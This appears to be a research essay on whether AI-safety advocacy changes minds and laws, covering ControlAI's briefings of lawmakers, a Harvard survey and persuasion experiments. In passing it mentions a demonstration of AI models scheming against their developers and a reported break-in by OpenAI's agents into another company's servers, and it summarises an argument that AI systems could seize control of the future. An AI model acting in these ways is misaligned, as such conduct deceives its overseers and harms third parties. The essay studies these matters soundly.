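Scientists who had built the atomic bomb faced a similar problem in 1945. That October, Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which President Truman supported. It would have given the military a strong role in controlling atomic research and set prison terms of years for revealing secrets. *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a history thesis (Drueding, 2004), describes how people from every major laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, gathered in Washington within a month to found a national federation. Most were young researchers, not the famous laboratory directors. Their speakers regularly visited citizens' groups and lecture halls across the country.

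According to a summary of Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the scientists argued that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation.

*National Committee on Atomic Information Records* (Kerwin, 2012) describes a committee founded in 1945 to explain atomic energy in non-technical language through the press, radio and a "speaker's bureau". The committee kept files of questionnaires, photographs and speeches for its speakers. Two large union federations, a national council of churches, the League of Women Voters and the National Council of Jewish Women cooperated with it. These groups had members all over the country who already met and trusted one another, an advantage that most AI safety organisations lack. Other groups arranged their own events. For example, a Hollywood civic organisation held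 meetings with speakers (Wisconsin Center for Film and Theater Research, *Fighting for Civilian Control of Atomic Power*).

The scientists won their first victory quickly. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that a House committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", had begun overhauling the bill. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) says that the four main laboratory sites agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week, and that Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. The speaker files of the committee that ran the bureau date from 1946 and 1947, so the bureau probably contributed little. Direct meetings and press coverage are more likely causes.

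Talks had more time to affect the replacement bill, which called for civilian control. Senator Brien McMahon introduced it in December 1945, and Truman signed it the following August. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, by the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz, names women's clubs, farmers and unions among the scientists' allies and credits public and political pressure with helping their cause. The scientists did not get everything they wanted. Senators added a committee through which the armed forces could advise on atomic policy, and the president could order the new civilian commission to hand over weapons.

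Historians generally think the scientists made a difference. Hinnershitz concludes that they succeeded in their broader mission, and quotes a legal scholar who in 1948 called them "a major political factor" in the legislation. Drueding counts the defeat of the first bill and the passage of the second as victories. Garisto, writing for the American physicists' professional society, goes further, saying they shaped the next half-century of science in government. But these accounts credit a campaign that combined talks with lobbying, newspaper articles and a powerful senator's support, so we can't tell from them how many votes the speakers won.

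The scientists failed at their larger aim, international control of atomic weapons. Melillo (2023) reports in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* that in October 1945 only 17% of Americans wanted the new UN Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs. The scientists turned to the advertising industry, and from late summer 1946 radio hosts told listeners to read newspapers, form discussion groups and stay informed. Melillo argues that the campaign failed partly because it never told people how they could help bring about international control. The scientists also disagreed among themselves and couldn't afford a pamphlet to explain the frightening radio messages.

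Drueding offers a more basic explanation, that American public support could not change the minds of foreign leaders. This better explains why the two campaigns turned out differently. An American who heard a talk about the McMahon bill could write to a senator who had a vote on it, but no senator could make the Soviet Union accept an agreement. A clearer appeal might have won over more Americans without changing the outcome. AI safety speakers who call for a global slowdown face the same difficulty, while those who support a particular state or national law are in a better position.

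The movement also suffered because opponents could attack its members. In the summer of 1946 the committee's executives fired its head, Daniel Melcher. They denied a political motive, but Drueding says FBI documents show they wanted to remove any potential communist influence. The committee dissolved in 1948.

### One evening at Harvard

Two people surveyed an audience of about 180 at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spent about 13 minutes making the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, from Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues. One was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

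*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey taken before and after the discussion. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. There were 129 responses before the event and 113 after it, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people who answered both times.

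Among those 89, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with each answer counted as the midpoint of its range. The reported median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but it could only jump from one range to another. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%, a net change of about seven people.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
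|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who knew nothing | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

People who knew little beforehand moved most, as expected if the arguments were new to them. None of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down, far too few to show that knowledge makes people resist the argument. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard many new arguments might have realised how little they knew before. This would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest.

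Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole group, people whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker would produce the same pattern by making people feel sure of something they only partly understood. No question tested whether people could explain the argument or its best objections.

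The audience was unusual from the start because people had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, and 96% agreed afterwards. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it.

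Without a control group, we can't rule out a demand effect, in which people change their answers to match what they think the host wants to hear. Anonymity reduces this pressure, but people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour know which answer he would like. Outside events are less of a concern, because little else was likely to change people's minds about AI in a single hour. The matched group may also leave out disappointed listeners, since 40 people answered only the first survey and some may have left early.

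Nobody contacted the audience again. In the op-ed experiment by Coppock and colleagues, about half of the effect disappeared within ten days. If the same happened here, the average increase would shrink from about six points to three. Soares also had an interest in the result, because he gave the talk and co-wrote the study. He and Kestin list most of these weaknesses, but an independent team should repeat the survey with other speakers, including one who argues that the danger is exaggerated.

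The AI Safety Awareness Project could run a stronger test through its libraries. When more libraries want a workshop than it can visit in one month, it could choose at random which go first. A few weeks after the first workshops, and before the later ones, it could survey everyone who had signed up at any of the libraries. This would provide a comparison group and a follow-up for little more than the cost of sending the survey.

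### What happens after a talk to a business

Half of the matched group at Harvard, 45 people, worked outside academia. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between academics and everyone else. This is weak evidence that a talk can affect working professionals as much as a university audience. But these people came to a bookshop event in their own time. Employees at a company conference may be there because their manager booked the speaker, and may be less interested or more sceptical.

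An employee's estimate of the risk is also a poor measure of what their company will do. A talk could raise that estimate by 20 points while the company kept buying the same AI products. Safety groups would learn more by tracking whether the company asked a supplier for safety test results, delayed a risky product or stopped lobbying against regulation.

Commercial bureaus tend to advertise their speakers' experience rather than results like these. National Speakers Bureau says that one of its speakers, the former OpenAI executive Zack Kass, has advised more than 500 executives, but it doesn't say what any of them did differently afterwards. A bureau could ask its clients six months after a talk which decisions had changed. But a manager who had spent $20,000 on the talk would have a reason to say it was useful, so purchasing records and written company policies would be better evidence.

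## Do briefings change what lawmakers do?

Advocates and experts brief lawmakers and their staff in private because a lawmaker who hears a worrying argument can question a minister, propose an amendment or vote, while an employee who hears it in a talk can rarely change what the company buys.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of the elected American county, city and township officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. British MPs have little time to learn about AI, because they typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. ControlAI, the British group that sponsors videos about AI risk, has built a campaign around briefing MPs.

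### From the first email to the request

García Martínez (2025) describes how she ran these briefings as a policy adviser at ControlAI in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She first looked for members with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to members she had no connection with. More of them accepted than she expected. When someone doesn't reply, she writes again, because a busy member may have missed the message. At the end of a meeting, she asks which colleagues might be interested and, if necessary, asks for an introduction.

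A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez starts with the 2023 extinction statement and hands over the list of people who signed it because, she says, a policy adviser lacks the authority to make such a claim alone. She then explains how developers train AI systems and why even experts understand little of how they work. As evidence, she shows a video of less than two minutes about an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers. She also brings recent newspaper articles, which members often ask to keep, and a poll by ControlAI and YouGov in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

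Members raise objections she has learned to expect. Some say company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment, and she answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could speak about the danger. One member said a company's board would stop a dangerous project. She suggests responding to this objection by asking whether boards always prevent harm.

Starting a meeting with famous names probably makes it more persuasive but also makes a signature harder to interpret. A member may sign because they trust Hinton, without having followed the argument about losing control of AI. García Martínez wants members to be able to explain the issue in their own words. That is a good standard, but the campaign's headline results only count signatures.

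Members are asked to support a public statement, and García Martínez (2026) gives its text in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It urges the UK to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Some members did sign, although staffers and MPs who saw the text in advance had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The statement is easier to sign than it sounds, because the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said and the UK had already promised the policy.

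Members also want to know what to do next. One interrupted a briefing to say they could "go home very aware" and still have no idea how to help. García Martínez now mentions practical steps earlier in the conversation. Supporters have since asked questions in committees, spoken in debates and written opinion articles.

Volunteers have adapted the method. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a guide for people meeting American legislators, fits it into 30 minutes: two for introductions, five on who is worried, seven on the main ideas, eight on solutions, and the rest for questions and requests. It asks legislators to seek a classified briefing on AI risks and to support a ban on superintelligence and an international treaty. Some of its claims are wrong. It says experts disagree only about whether the risk is 10% or 50%, so that "even the floor is 10%", but the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers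 was 5%. A legislator whose staff checked that claim would have reason to distrust the rest.

ControlAI also has an online tool for writing to representatives. Andrea Miotti (2026), its chief executive, reports that by January 2026 more than 30,000 people in the US and UK had used the group's tools to send over 160,000 messages, or about five each. British subscribers to its mailing list sent just over 10,000 of these. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza (2026) estimates that the subscribers' emails alone won between five and ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may have helped more by making parliamentarians willing to accept a meeting.

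### What ControlAI reports

The figures below come from ControlAI or from lgonza, who wrote the assessment with a co-author. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclosed these ties and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

| Date | Briefings | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 70 UK parliamentarians | About one in three of those briefed |
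| January 2026 | More than 200 parliamentarians since December 2024 | More than 110 in the UK; about one in two of those briefed there |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers, and more than 90 US congressional offices | No new figure |
| May 2026 | More than 160 UK meetings | 125 in the UK |

The totals for January and March include other countries, so dividing the 110 British supporters by 200 would give a misleading rate. By March, ControlAI had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany, with one employee in each country. The 125 British supporters in May were 93 members of the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

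About three people worked full-time on briefing British politicians, and they recruited 125 lawmakers in 16 months. That is impressive for such a small team, and lgonza concludes that the campaign was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. The comparison changes if we count only MPs, who have the most power over legislation.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year |
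|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| The People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. Its total looks higher because it also includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The older campaigns had the advantage of starting with an issue that politicians already recognised. A poll had found 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge started, whereas few people had heard of superintelligence. The Big Ask also only required MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. But that campaign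 ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI's has not yet resulted in a law.

### Why one in two is not an effect size

Measuring the effect of a briefing, like measuring the effect of a course, requires a comparison group, and ControlAI's rate of about one in two (48.5% by May 2026) has none. The rate sensibly excludes members who supported the campaign before their meeting, but it also excludes everyone who declined or ignored the invitation. Members who spend 45 minutes hearing about AI risk are probably more worried or curious about it than their colleagues.

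The rate falls sharply if it includes lawmakers who never came to a meeting. Miotti says that ControlAI started by contacting all UK lawmakers, and its 125 supporters are about 9% of them. The campaign could therefore claim to have persuaded about half of the lawmakers it met or 9% of those it contacted, but neither figure measures the effect of a briefing.

Some members certainly didn't need a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with people who could still be won over, a 48.5% rate would yield only about 78 supporters, so more than 40 of the 125 probably joined in some other way.

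The share of members who signed also rose over time. If a third of the first 70 or so signed, and nearly half of all 160 had signed by May 2026, then roughly six in ten of the later ones signed. García Martínez thinks momentum explains much of this. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, but after 40 or 50 had joined, they began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. She also names two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. Officials can change their minds quickly after such events. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

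ControlAI's campaign as a whole probably still deserves credit for nearly all the signatures, because very few British politicians would have signed a statement on extinction from AI if nobody had asked them. Before the campaign, according to lgonza, the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed one was Ted Lieu, a US congressman. But the rate doesn't show whether the 45-minute meeting was necessary, whether it changed anyone's beliefs, or whether the signatures made a new law more likely.

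### From signatures to legislation

In January 2026, supporters in the House of Lords raised the threat from superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium. Debates put ministers on record but don't oblige the government to act.

In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's input. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have let ministers gain the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The power would have applied only when an AI system had helped cause a security failure that threatened catastrophe, such as severe harm to human life on a large scale. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it. Ministers would have had to report to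 Parliament every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

Eleven other MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, sponsored Sobel's amendment. The government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. On 16 June the Commons considered it together with dozens of other proposed changes (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments on which members voted that day, and Sobel's is not among them. The Commons rejected all three and passed the bill without the shutdown power.

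The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026)). On 19 October the government then tabled its own amendment about learning from AI security incidents and preventing repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the plan, describes a new government clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalise those that refuse.

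ControlAI's supporters had spent months pressing for AI powers in this bill, so they may have helped bring about the government's clause. But in July, between Sobel's attempt and the government's, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, which gave ministers a strong reason to act even without the campaign. The government's clause also differs from Sobel's because it is meant for testing and inspecting systems, not switching them off. Learning whether the campaign influenced the officials who wrote the clause would require interviewing them.

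ControlAI's role is much clearer in a bill to ban superintelligence that Sobel introduced on 8 September. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says that ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to damage national security because it can displace or get round the human authorities. It would also restrict the "precursors" that developers would need to build one.

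Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. In May, 93 members at Westminster had supported the milder statement, so asking for an outright ban did not drive most politicians away. However, the letter may have attracted different people, and it followed the July break-in. The government said it did not support the bill. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government time, so the bill's second reading, set for 13 November 2026, was unlikely to bring a ban much closer.

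### Canada and the United States

Miotti says that the group's work led to a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament. He testified, as did people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. lgonza reports that one employee had met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, so some of those lawmakers plausibly helped arrange the hearings. The testimony shows that legislators were willing to hear from safety advocates at length and on the record. But both claims about what caused the hearings come from ControlAI or people close to it, and a committee might have held hearings on AI in 2026 anyway.

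In the United States, the main difficulty is working out whom ControlAI has briefed. ControlAI claims to have given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. lgonza separates the two groups, reporting briefings for 18 members and for staff at more than 90 offices. The count of members is more informative, because an aide may not pass the information on to their boss.

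ControlAI has also supported a bipartisan bill that would let federal regulators limit or shut down dangerous AI systems, described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from Rep. Lieu's office. This support does not show that ControlAI's briefings produced the bill. Lieu signed the extinction statement about two years before ControlAI began working in Congress, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* links that autumn's surge of interest to the OpenAI incident.

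### Boot camps, fellows, witnesses and companies

Boot camps offer congressional staff days of teaching instead of a single meeting. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI has run one, and *HAI Policy Boot Camp* gives its lessons for lawmakers. Staff draft bills and advise on votes, so what they learn may affect many decisions, which also makes the effect hard to trace. The best result might be that an aide notices two years later that a definition in a bill makes no sense, which is harder to count than the members who sign a campaign's statement.

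Policy fellowships go further than briefings by placing specialists in policymakers' offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, pays people with technical knowledge to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The main objection, raised in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), concerns its funding. Horizon's largest backer was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which had ties to leading AI companies. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harm, and perhaps promote rules that suit those companies.

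Horizon replied that it does not choose fellows for their belief in long-term AI risk and that it exists to supply expertise, not to promote policies. The offices that host fellows also decide what work to give them. The Tarbell Center defends its journalists in much the same way, and its defence has the same weakness. An office can direct a fellow's work, but someone else has already decided who is available to it for free. Congress could remove much of the problem by paying for its own technical staff.

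One advantage of expert testimony is that lawmakers can hear people disagree. At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us but still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. A member who had attended only a ControlAI briefing might not have heard that combination of views. But the discussion also covered pornography, energy use, the war with Iran and how to attract AI firms to a district, which left little time for any one topic.

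AI companies brief lawmakers too. They know things about their unreleased models that campaigners can't, but they also have an interest in how Congress responds. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee about models that can find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

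Members of the committee seemed more affected by a demonstration at another briefing, where they saw how someone could use AI models stripped of their safeguards to plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said that guardrails were needed. Lawmakers can judge a demonstration like this without having to trust a list of signatories. But this one was about people misusing AI, and it may not have made members more worried about superintelligence.

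Campaigners who brief backbenchers also compete with companies that meet ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the count doesn't show what the companies asked for. But it suggests why a campaign could win over many backbenchers while the government still declined to support its bill.

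### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested one part of this process, the first email. In late 2021, they worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, about 7,300 in total. Each office was randomly assigned one of six emails, so the groups should have been otherwise alike, and a difference in their responses should reflect the emails.

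The emails varied in two respects. One was what they offered to persuade the reader:

- A narrative told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him, or the growing competition between the US and China.
- Expert information gave facts about AI and linked to a fact sheet.
- The control message described the think tank and linked to its website.

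The emails also framed AI as an issue of either economic and technological competition or ethics, so the three kinds of content and two framings made six different emails. Every email invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. They had preregistered their plan, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

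Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control message, and narratives raised it by 34%. These are relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control message, for example, 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the narrative. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective despite the gap between these figures. Narratives can therefore engage legislators about as well as expert information does, even on a technical subject, where one might expect legislators to care mainly about expertise.

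Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical emails did as well as the economic ones with both parties. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did states that had not yet passed laws on AI. This is a problem for briefing campaigns, because the offices that most need information may have nobody free to read it.

The experiment measured attention rather than persuasion, since it did not record votes, bill sponsorship or views. The person who clicked may well have been an aide. The measure of attention also has a weakness, because the control email linked to an organisation's website while the others offered a story or a fact sheet. Some people may have found those links more interesting without becoming any more concerned about AI.

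The experiment also dates from 2021, when few legislators received much email about AI. An invitation sent today competes with many more. A story about a wrongful arrest describes something that has already happened to a real person. An email about extinction can't include a story like that, so advocates can't assume it would do as well. The experiment is still useful to a group like ControlAI, which needs people to open its emails before it can brief them. ControlAI could run the same test by randomly varying its invitations and counting the meetings that follow from each version.

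### Experiments that measured votes and policies

Research in other fields has tracked lawmakers as far as their votes. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly chose which Michigan legislators would receive phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. This is better evidence for contacting politicians than surveys of what congressional staff say would sway them. But opposing bullying is popular and carries little political risk, and phoning takes more effort than sending a ready-made email.

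Adam Zelizer's experiment is closer to what ControlAI does. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) describes a state legislature where members were chosen at random to receive briefings about particular bills. Those who were briefed were more likely to cosponsor the bill, which means publicly adding their names to it. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), Zelizer found that legislators also took cues from colleagues. That makes García Martínez's account of support spreading from member to member more believable, though it doesn't confirm her explanation of why it happened in Britain.

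*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four other field experiments on lobbying, in two state legislatures, none of which showed an effect. Results may differ depending on who does the briefing and whether members had already made up their minds. The mixed results are a good reason not to assume that a briefing worked because the meeting was polite.

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley and colleagues (2021) tested a longer relationship between researchers and lawmakers in the US Congress. Their programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, connects congressional offices with researchers who study children and families. Offices randomly assigned to the programme later placed more value on research for understanding an issue than the other offices did, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. This is a real change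 in legislators' work, but a bill that uses research isn't necessarily a better bill, and most bills in Congress never become law.

The clearest evidence that explaining research to officials can change the policies they adopt comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 municipalities. In one, researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Informing a mayor made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

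A Brazilian mayor, however, could order the letters without anyone's approval, and the letters brought in money. A British backbencher convinced by a ControlAI briefing that superintelligence should be illegal has to persuade a government that has already refused, and a British ban would not bind the American companies most likely to build it. The mayors' behaviour is better evidence of how officials would respond to smaller requests that one person can grant, such as asking a minister to order safety tests of the AI systems their department buys.

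## Which messages change what people believe about AI risk?

Campaigners trying to persuade voters and lawmakers can explain how a superintelligence might escape human control, quote famous scientists, or begin with risks to jobs and children. Researchers and campaign groups have tested such messages by showing them to people and asking for their views of AI. The messages usually made people more worried, but the effect varied widely in size, partly because the tests used different methods.

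### Two polls that seem to disagree

Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten online surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. The group, which campaigns for more public awareness of existential risk, showed participants a news article or video about the dangers of AI. Before and after, participants listed events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. Depending on the article or video, 26% to 64% of participants moved AI up their list or added it. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about the same increase as at the Harvard event.

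In April 2023 Existential Risk Observatory ran seven more surveys with 350 Americans, using new items. AI moved up the list for 52% of people who saw an item from The Economist, but for only about 30% of those who saw either of two items from Fox News. Mean estimates of the extinction risk rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The group suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because more than 80% of participants trusted The Economist and only about 58% trusted Fox News. But with 50 people per item, chance alone could easily produce a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst of seven equally good items. Trust in the outlet also can't explain why one Time magazine article, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for AI development to stop, raised estimates most, while another Time article was one of the two that raised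 them least.

The list of extinction events is a weak measure, because people who name AI as a possible cause right after watching a video about AI causing extinction may only be recalling the video.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found much smaller effects in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* The project polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, including 500 in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or take away much of its power, read and rated one of eleven short arguments, then gave their estimate again.

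AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the kind of argument they read. In one, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own and are capable enough to gain power, but fail to give them goals that fit human welfare. The systems then control most of the future and direct it against human interests. One counterargument listed is that AI may not tend to have bad goals.

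In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The mean rose by "about 1.3%", which almost certainly means percentage points, though AI Impacts doesn't give the unit. The average estimate was 24%, so a relative increase of 1.3% would be only about 0.3 points, which a poll of this size could hardly detect.

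In the first round, which included the counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it still said they found the argument fairly compelling.

### Why the results differ

| | Existential Risk Observatory, first study | AI Impacts, main round |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A news article or video | One short written argument |
| What people estimated | The chance of extinction from AI in the next century | The chance of extinction or a substantial loss of power if humanity develops very advanced AI |
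| Mean estimate | 13.5% before, 20.3% after | 24% overall |
| Mean change | +6.8 points | About +1.3 points |

Both polls asked people the same question before and after a message about danger, all within a few minutes. This can create a demand effect, where people change their answers because they think they are expected to. Since both polls have this weakness, it explains the gap between their results only if the pressure was stronger in one of them. The pressure may have been weaker in the AI Impacts poll, which asked participants what they thought of the argument and how compelling it was before they gave their second estimate. Those questions may have prompted some to look for faults.

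The type of material probably mattered more, because a news report has a presenter, experts and several minutes to build a case, while a short argument has a few sentences. In the Observatory's first study, videos also had a larger effect than articles.

The two groups also counted changes differently. The Observatory's awareness figures count anyone who moved AI down the list as showing "no effect". Under a similar rule, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments worked on 20% of people and left out the 15% who moved the other way. The Observatory's mean estimates avoid this problem because they include decreases as well as increases.

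Even the answer format affected the results. AI Impacts had some people type a number, others use a slider and others choose from buttons with ranges such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave lower estimates from the start. The investigators suspect the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

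The counterarguments are the most important difference for campaigners, even though only 40 people took part in that round. A message that works when people hear nothing else may fail once they hear a reply, and voters also hear from companies and politicians who think the danger is exaggerated. The other side tests its messages too. The consultancy Teneo tested several arguments in favour of AI in Britain, and its *Persuasion with precision* reports that only one measurably changed opinion, raising support for AI from 45% to 56%.

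### A comparison group and a follow-up

The blogger Scott Alexander ran an older experiment that avoids some of these problems. He asked about 3,000 readers to read one of five online essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Slate Star Codex, 2016). Four essays argued that AI could be dangerous. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Only half the participants answered questions about AI before reading, so the others had no earlier answers to move away from.

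Participants' concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. People who read one of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned afterwards than those who read the placebo, but no AI essay was clearly more effective than the others. Beliefs about particular steps in the argument changed by similar or smaller amounts. For example, the average rating of how likely a superintelligence was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8.

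About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, fairly close to the opinion-article experiment, where about half lasted. Careful readers seem to be able to stay somewhat more worried for at least a month.

The participants in Slate Star Codex's experiment were unusual because they already read the blog, and 60% said they knew the debate about AI risk fairly well. Of the 3,627 who completed the first survey, 1,280 did not complete the second. If the essays had less effect on the people who dropped out, the lasting effect would look larger than it was.

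One reader pointed out that participants could tell whether their essay was meant to persuade them, and might have given a polite answer to a blogger they liked. Skipping the first set of questions for half the participants doesn't solve this, since someone can be polite without remembering an earlier number. Alexander replied that some people who got the placebo essay had written to ask what it had to do with AI risk, so at least they had not worked out the design.

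None of the other experiments described here contacted participants again, so they provide no evidence on whether the effect of a video, a headline or a focus group lasts even a week. Alexander's result doesn't show whether an effect lasts a year, and it dates from long before ChatGPT. People now hear about AI all the time, which could reinforce a message or drown it out.

### Do stories about extinction distract from present harm?

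Some critics object to the extinction message, even if it persuades people, because they think it distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how societies assess risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Emily Bender, who later criticised *The AI Doc*, has also argued for focusing on present harm.

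Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times, so the headlines differed in topic but not in style.

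The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harm. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

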